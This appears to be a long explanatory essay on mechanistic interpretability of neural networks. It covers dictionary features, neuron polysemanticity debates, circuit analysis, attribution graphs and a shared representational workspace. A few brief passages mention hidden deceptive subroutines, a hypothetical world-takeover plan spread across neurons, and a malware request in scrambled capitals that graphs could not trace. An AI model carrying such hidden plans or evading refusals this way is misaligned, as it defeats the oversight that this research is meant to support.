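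The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Even in the largest, which had 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, starting from different random weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. If the dictionary listed the network's own variables, the autoencoder's starting weights shouldn't matter this much.

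A readable feature may not be evidence that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models and on copies of these models with random weights. Machine-written descriptions of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in it. The features in the random networks tended to be simpler, often tied to single tokens, but the usual scores for readability didn't reflect this.

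Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that the early excitement had faded by 2025. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text. Dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies.

### The V-shaped neuron

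Nick Cammarata argued in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. He calls this claim a working hypothesis. He had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons, so he was criticising conclusions he had helped to spread. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and therefore benefits if people believe models are readable.

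Cammarata looked again at the images that most activate the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times, for one thing they had in common. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

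The flames are better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, because a rule made up to fit cats and cars will fit them anyway, but nobody would predict flames from the description "cat or car". Still, the V shape can't fully explain the neuron's responses. A dobermann's head is fairly wedge-shaped, yet Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face. It is also not obvious how the V shape would account for cat legs.

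On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature that connects them, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. That is more plausible than a pure V detector, but it means "V shape" may be an incomplete description. A reader who knows only that label would expect the neuron to respond equally to all V shapes, and would also need to know if it prefers those on cats and cars.

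Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car detector seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the connections are ordinary reuse of a shape that cars and dogs share. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

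### Recursive generalization

His alternative explanation for neurons with several meanings is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things close to what it already detects, then things close to those. One neuron he followed first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would take it for an arbitrary mixture.

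Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64, which turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they were "pr" words too.

If Cammarata is right, an investigator can find the reasons for a neuron's mixture of meanings. Under superposition, by contrast, a network could combine features in many ways that work almost equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings gives no clue to the others. But a neuron with an orderly history may still have several meanings. The neuron sends the same signal for "do it yourself" as for "iy", so later neurons have to use other information to tell the two apart. Cammarata recommends treating such a neuron as having a few grouped meanings. This is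 a reasonable way to document it, but a programmer would hope for a variable with a single meaning.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames an architecture that kept the late layers from learning properly. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, he finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Even the least readable neurons he could find in the original network seemed to have expanded to cover related concepts rather than unrelated ones.

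Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition implies that smaller networks, which have less room, should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

This is a fairly direct test of the two explanations, and it also bears on Dai's argument. The architectural changes were meant to improve performance, not readability, but in this case they apparently brought both, whereas Dai expected the two to conflict. The measurement is weak because the person proposing the theory judged which features were "easily interpretable". InceptionV1 is also only an image classifier, and the features of photographs may be much easier to name than those of text.

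### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Its neurons are slightly more complicated than the one defined at the start. Each multiplies two totals together:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of replacing negative numbers by zero, so g · x acts as a gate that is open when g · x is positive. The other total, u · x, can have either sign. A neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and a neuron's two poles can do different jobs.

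The audit estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He warns that the percentages depend on several choices. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so it looks more specific if the analyst counts only strong activations. Counting only those, in small samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. Another choice is whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing.

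The tools can also make a neuron look worse than it is. They evaluated the *Titanic* neuron partly on text before it fired, so they missed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

The essay puts the 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 a few sentences apart, and some readers took the difference as progress on a single scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the work but objected that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. They come from different models and involve different units and tests. Hindustan Times reported that Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, which gives a closer comparison.

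| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | 500 | Preliminary audit |
| Test | A description captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Counting each pole of a neuron separately makes the test easier to pass. A neuron that detects Canada at one pole and semicolons at the other then counts as two parts with one job each, instead of one part with two jobs.

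The tests can also disagree in both directions. Suppose a neuron fires only on mentions of Canada, but much more strongly on some than on others for no apparent reason. It has one main meaning, but the description "Canada" might not predict half the variance in its firing. A neuron that fires equally for cats and cars has two meanings, but could pass the 2023 test with the description "cats and cars".

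So the rise from 1.7% to about 70% in the same model combines better tools with an easier question, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to run the 2023 test on the new descriptions. The 70% is still striking, because sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, but different standards for "one main meaning" could change the result much more.

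### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports more systematic tests. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many separate groups of neurons, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them.

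They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Under the scaling law from Shah and Filan's discussion, training with a little over half the compute would raise the error by about as much. That is a real loss of compute, but far smaller than the factor of ten or a hundred that Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders. This comparison is rough, because other scaling laws would give a larger loss and the two experiments changed different parts of different models.

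Weak activations are often the hardest to describe, but a reader can ignore most of them, because removing them changes the model's predictions little on average. A rare behaviour could still depend on them without affecting that average much.

Next, Tigges and colleagues examined what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drive each firing and which later neurons use it, rather than asking whether the texts that excite a neuron look alike. They then grouped firings with similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The others had only a few modes that mattered. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They called some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

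This defines a job better than similarity between texts does, because it depends less on the reader's taste. But clustering can produce tidy groups from almost anything, and the random transformers showed how easily a method can find meaning where there is none. Tigges and colleagues therefore compare neurons with random directions as a baseline. The case for neurons as special units depends on their modes being tidier than those of random directions.

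Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve.
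- The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy contrast. A judge told that a neuron is about Colorado will rarely pick a passage about soup. But when firings are rare, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. It would correctly pick 95 of the 100 but also wrongly pick nearly 5,000 others, so fewer than one in fifty of its picks would be right.

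The other two tests are more convincing. The repair test checks whether the description can replace the neuron, which is close to Filan's requirement that the pseudocode could replace the network. The remaining 27% shows that the descriptions aren't yet good enough for that, even for strong activations and one neuron at a time. Writing text that sets a record requires understanding what the neuron responds to, but doesn't reveal what else might make it fire.

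### Neurons needed per token

All of the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how they change with model size. It is an unreviewed forum post of 28 November that summarises a longer paper on the group's website. The group tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each one, they found how many neurons must be kept on each token for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

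Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that it needed for each token went up. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Growth in size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
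|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The post's title goes further than the group's findings. Even if a model used 286,000 neurons per token, each could still have one clear job, and the group hasn't yet tested what the neurons mean, though it plans to. It did show that following a single prediction neuron by neuron takes more work in a larger model. But in every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model, whereas Shah had expected the effort of understanding to grow faster than the model. The count leaves out the interactions between neurons.

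inneratom-ai also found that the companion paper's headline figure flatters the model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. That is still a small share, but half as large again as 7.8%.

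The experts may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of tokens, the expert's neurons will respond to a narrow range of things partly because they never receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting of the tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the problem may be smaller there.

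### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely as the next word. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by the texts that make it fire, and an automated description of when it fires didn't mention John.

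In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't include cases where a neuron contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reader doesn't need a new vocabulary for each layer.

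Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A reader could therefore understand how the model recalls a fact, although no single line of pseudocode would hold it.

Superposition may occur in the residual stream rather than in MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the stream because there is much more need for compression there. As Elhage and colleagues noted, the neurons that write to the stream far outnumber its dimensions. Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons use superposition, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. She also notes that VPD, the method Bushnaq and colleagues used to split up a small language model, found fewer pieces in use in the MLP layers than those layers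 have neurons. On this view, autoencoders may have been sensible for studying the stream but unnecessary for studying neurons.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked out the rotation algorithm for modular addition. According to IBTimes UK, he called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

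The complaint about looseness is fair, because almost any two things have something in common. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It's easy to describe both as "small dark marks on a pale surface", and that might be the neuron's real job or a coincidence. We can test the description by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures, such as ladybirds or sheet music. Cammarata's essay has some evidence of this sort, like the flames, but its audit mostly reports whether a description seems to fit. The companion paper has a better answer to Nanda, since Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's jobs by its connections and score the descriptions on their predictions.

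Nanda also worries that people may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything. The evidence so far doesn't remove this worry, because the descriptions work best for strong activations and the tests mostly use ordinary text, where a rare second function would seldom show up. A developer looking for a subroutine that deceives people can't assume it will use the parts of the model that are easiest to describe.

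Even a complete description of every neuron might not explain what a model is doing. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to Nanda, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone with accurate labels for both neurons could not infer the plan from them.

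## How do the parts of a language model work together, and where does the account break off?

A list of labelled neurons is like the list of variables at the top of a program, without the lines that compute one variable from another. Researchers have mostly looked for those computations one behaviour at a time. They pick something the model can do and search for its circuit, the parts and connections that produce that behaviour.

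### Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. Its main steps fit into three lines of pseudocode:

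| Step | Word where it happens | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| seen = position of an earlier copy of this word | Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads, induction heads |
| skip = seen | Final "to" | S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) |
| output an earlier name, ignoring the one at skip | Final "to" | Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) |

Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

In the first step, the duplicate-token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and record its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. An earlier head has recorded at "went" that the previous word was "John", and the induction heads find that record. Induction heads normally copy the word they find, which lets the model repeat a phrase. Here the later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", so a reader who knew only their usual function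 would misread this line.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". They also carry the name itself, but the position has more effect. Passing the position is like passing a pointer in an ordinary program, which gives the address of a piece of data instead of the data.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". The lead averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Then, one head at a time, they replaced what the head sent along a particular path with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the lead fell sharply, the path mattered. This led them to the name movers, then to the heads that control where the name movers look, and then to the heads that feed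 into those.

If the pseudocode is right, the model should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 Small then scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, against 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

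The account covers only the choice between the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small is about 80% accurate on this task, although Wang and colleagues found that it ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. The lower figure apparently counts only cases where the right name is the model's top choice among all words, and the circuit doesn't explain why the model produces a name at all. Wang and colleagues also didn't study the MLP layers. The model can still do the task without any one of them except the first, but it fails without all the later ones.

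### Parts that take over from each other

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues switched off all three. To their surprise, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. Before the three were switched off, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the subject.

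This is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to find out what a part does. Three heads in GPT-2 Small do the most to produce the answer, but a programmer who tested them like lines of code, by deleting them and looking for a change, would have concluded that they were useless.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing. But in 2023 McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that had trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the effect. They named this the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda also found it when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, though the compensation was partial and varied a lot between prompts.

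Some of this compensation happens simply because GPT-2 Small also has heads that lower the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues found that one of them, head 10.7, reduces the scores of words that earlier layers already favour and that have appeared in the text. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the lead of "Mary" and this head takes away 2, leaving 3. Ablating the name movers leaves the head with nothing to reduce, so the lead falls from 3 to 0. The measured loss is 3, although the name movers were contributing 5.

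This example has no spare part, but the effects of the parts don't add up, so testing them separately gives the wrong totals. To be certain that a circuit of 26 heads is complete, researchers would have to compare it with the whole model after removing each of the about 67 million possible subsets of those heads from both. Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Their circuit alone reproduced 87% of the lead, and it matched the whole model well when they removed random heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original lead.

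### Attribution graphs

Finding the circuit for "Mary" took a lot of manual work, and its parts are whole attention heads, each of which may do many unrelated things in other contexts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses finer parts, called features, and works on any prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model predicted one token.

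The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a set of activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = J(Eₗ xₗ)
ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

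Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists how active each feature is, and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum ŷₗ predicts what the MLP layer adds to the stream. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises errors in ŷₗ and the use of many features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

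If the transcoder stands in for all the MLP layers, the result is a replacement model made of features that a person can try to read. It is a poor substitute for the original. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy prompts on which the original was very confident. They therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study:

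1. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. The output then matches the original exactly.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head looks where it looked in the original run. They also freeze the normalisation steps.
3. They calculate the connections. With everything else fixed, the total input to a feature is a plain sum, and feature s contributes its activation times a weight, aₛwₛₜ, to feature t.
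4. They prune the graph, keeping the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the connections.
5. They group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

Pruning is essential because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and Ameisen and colleagues simplify it further for the diagrams they publish.

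A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then produces "Austin". The team could manipulate the Texas step. The model also seems to plan its rhymes. Features for possible rhyming words are active before it starts a line of verse, and they influence how it builds the line. After a line ending in "grab it", one such word was "rabbit", and when the team suppressed it, the model ended the new line with "habit" instead.

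Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind present replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. But the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the examples in the papers show what the method can do when it works.

### How a language model adds

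Addition is the easiest case to check, because researchers can test a feature on every problem of a given size. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size of the answer along separate paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for the combination 6 + 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other, features represent a sum of around 92. Together, the two paths determine the answer, 95.

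When Ameisen and colleagues set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal values, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the answer's first digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last. If that pattern held, doing the same to the "ends in 9" features would have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much into the first result.

The graph also explains why the model needs a feature for 6 + 9 at all. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose one tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly, and f(x, y) is its total input for the problem x + y. Then

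f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature activates above zero for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one term on the right must also be positive, so it wrongly activates for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of digits, much like a times table but for addition.

Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models in 2024 as a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or a number with a particular last digit, and that together favour the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark described it in 2025 as rotation on a helix. In their account, a model represents a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

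a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

It then adds by combining angles, like the small networks that learned modular addition.

The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest, since one starts from what the neurons do and the other from how the model represents numbers. A neuron that reads the circles can easily behave like a heuristic. Consider this sum of three waves:

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(a − 6)/5) + cos(2π(a − 6)/2)

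It equals 3 for every number ending in 6 and is at most 0.5 for every other whole number. A neuron that subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative values with zero would be an "ends in 6" detector built entirely from rotations. Ameisen and colleagues similarly see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method.

Some disagreement remains because the graphs contain important features for results that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves don't describe these well. The choice of description also affects the length of the pseudocode. A single rule for combining angles takes a few lines, but a list of heuristics could take hundreds. Almost none of the features that Ameisen and colleagues found represent the full answer until the last layers.

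Even for addition, features were hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature detected sums ending in 5 when they had seen its activity only on ordinary text, but it actually detected 6 + 9. They could correct the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems with numbers below 100, but nobody can make such a plot for a feature that seems to detect harmful requests.

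### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple, but the graph then can't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it leaves out that a head found "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". A graph of the circuit for "Mary" and "John" would have the same gap, because the circuit's S-inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. With attention frozen, the graph would connect the earlier "Mary" to the prediction "Mary" without showing why heads attended to that name.

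The problem also affects less trivial cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the model's answer, "B", to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the graphs to attention. An attention head compares information at two tokens to set how much one draws on the other, so they split that comparison into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. This fills a gap in the graphs but adds many more interactions to read. If each token has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for each head and every two tokens.

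Features can also be the wrong unit. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to know when to start a new line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve. Individual features each cover a stretch of this curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve so that it lines up with a similar one for the line width, which lets them detect that the end of the line is near. A graph of features breaks this rotation into many small interactions, and the geometric description is much shorter.

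Some gaps have no such remedy yet. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, though a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find those features among millions of other inactive ones and then work out what kept them off.

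### A shared workspace

All of these parts communicate through the residual stream, but each pair could still use its own format rather than a common one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that some of this communication uses a common format. They looked for directions in the stream that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

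To find them, they calculated how a small change to the stream h at layer l would change the final stream at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying the stream by Jₗ and then by the model's final matrix gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those that the stream at that layer makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts. Because of the averaging, a word can score highly even when the model isn't about to say it.

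On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

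The method also worked on rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Exchanging "fight" for "light" made it end the line with "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

The same directions seem to serve many operations. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 such operations, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The weights are also consistent with this shared use. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies them from token to token.

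Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, in which specialised processes in the brain make their results available to many others. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain, but the shared format is what matters for reading a network.

A shared format could make a network much easier to read. If a thousand modules each wrote to and read from a common board, a reader would have 2,000 links to check instead of half a million pairs of modules. She could also read the board itself, as Gurnee and colleagues do, without knowing how any module works. But programmers try to avoid variables that every part of a program can read and change, because a change made in one part can affect all the others.

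A lot of the model's work also bypasses the workspace. About 25 of these word directions are usually active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

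The same thing happened with line lengths. While the model was continuing a text and breaking its lines correctly, no numbers appeared in the workspace. When the team asked for the number of characters in a line, they did. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke its lines. So the model uses the same information along at least two routes, and someone who read only the workspace would miss the one that controls the line breaks.

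The finding is therefore not evidence for modules in Simon's sense. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that processing outside the workspace is divided into clearly separate modules with specific functions, so the rest of the model could be well organized or badly tangled.

### From a trace to a program

An attribution graph records what happened on one prompt, which programmers call a trace. If a program contains the line "if the name is famous, answer, otherwise decline", a trace of a question about Michael Jordan shows that the program answered, but not that it would decline if the name weren't famous. Recovering the whole program would require traces of many questions and a way to combine them.

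Wang and colleagues' circuit is closer to a program, since it covers sentences from 15 templates with any names, places and objects, but its three lines apply only to sentences of that type. Ameisen and colleagues say circuit research aims to find interpretable units and connections that are valid for every input, and they acknowledge that their own graphs are valid only locally.

Combining traces is hard because they may not share any parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model outputs "during", and features in larger transcoders were even narrower. A reader who labeled the features in one graph "say 'during'" would have to label the next graph's features from scratch.

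Another approach is to ignore prompts and read the connections directly from the weights. The weight Vₛₜ between two features in a transcoder doesn't depend on the prompt, at least for connections that don't pass through attention. But since millions of features share the residual stream, nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduce it by adjusting each weight for how often the two features occur together:

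adjusted weight = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

If features s and t are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes any connection through which one feature always switches another off, because those two features are never active together.

The approach worked best on addition. Ameisen and colleagues applied it only to the 18-layer model's 2,931 features that are active on two-digit problems, and could interpret most of the connections. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This is the closest anyone has come to extracting a program from an ordinary language model with these graphs, and it covers only one operation on small numbers. Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs cover every input, but they come from networks that learned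 only one formal task.

Work in 2026 has mostly made traces easier to read. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that describes attribution graphs automatically. It groups related neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, describes what drives each group and what the group contributes to, and has another language model summarise the descriptions. Its tests include questions like the one about Dallas, as well as harmful medical advice. The system replaces the grouping and labelling that Ameisen and colleagues did by hand, but it doesn't turn the descriptions into a program.

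*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search for interesting graphs that didn't start from a chosen behaviour. Language models annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. People then reviewed the top ten and found two interesting. In one, the small model Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model seems to have been heading for a phrase like "Fork of the Flathead River". Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so more than two of the 1,000 may be interesting.

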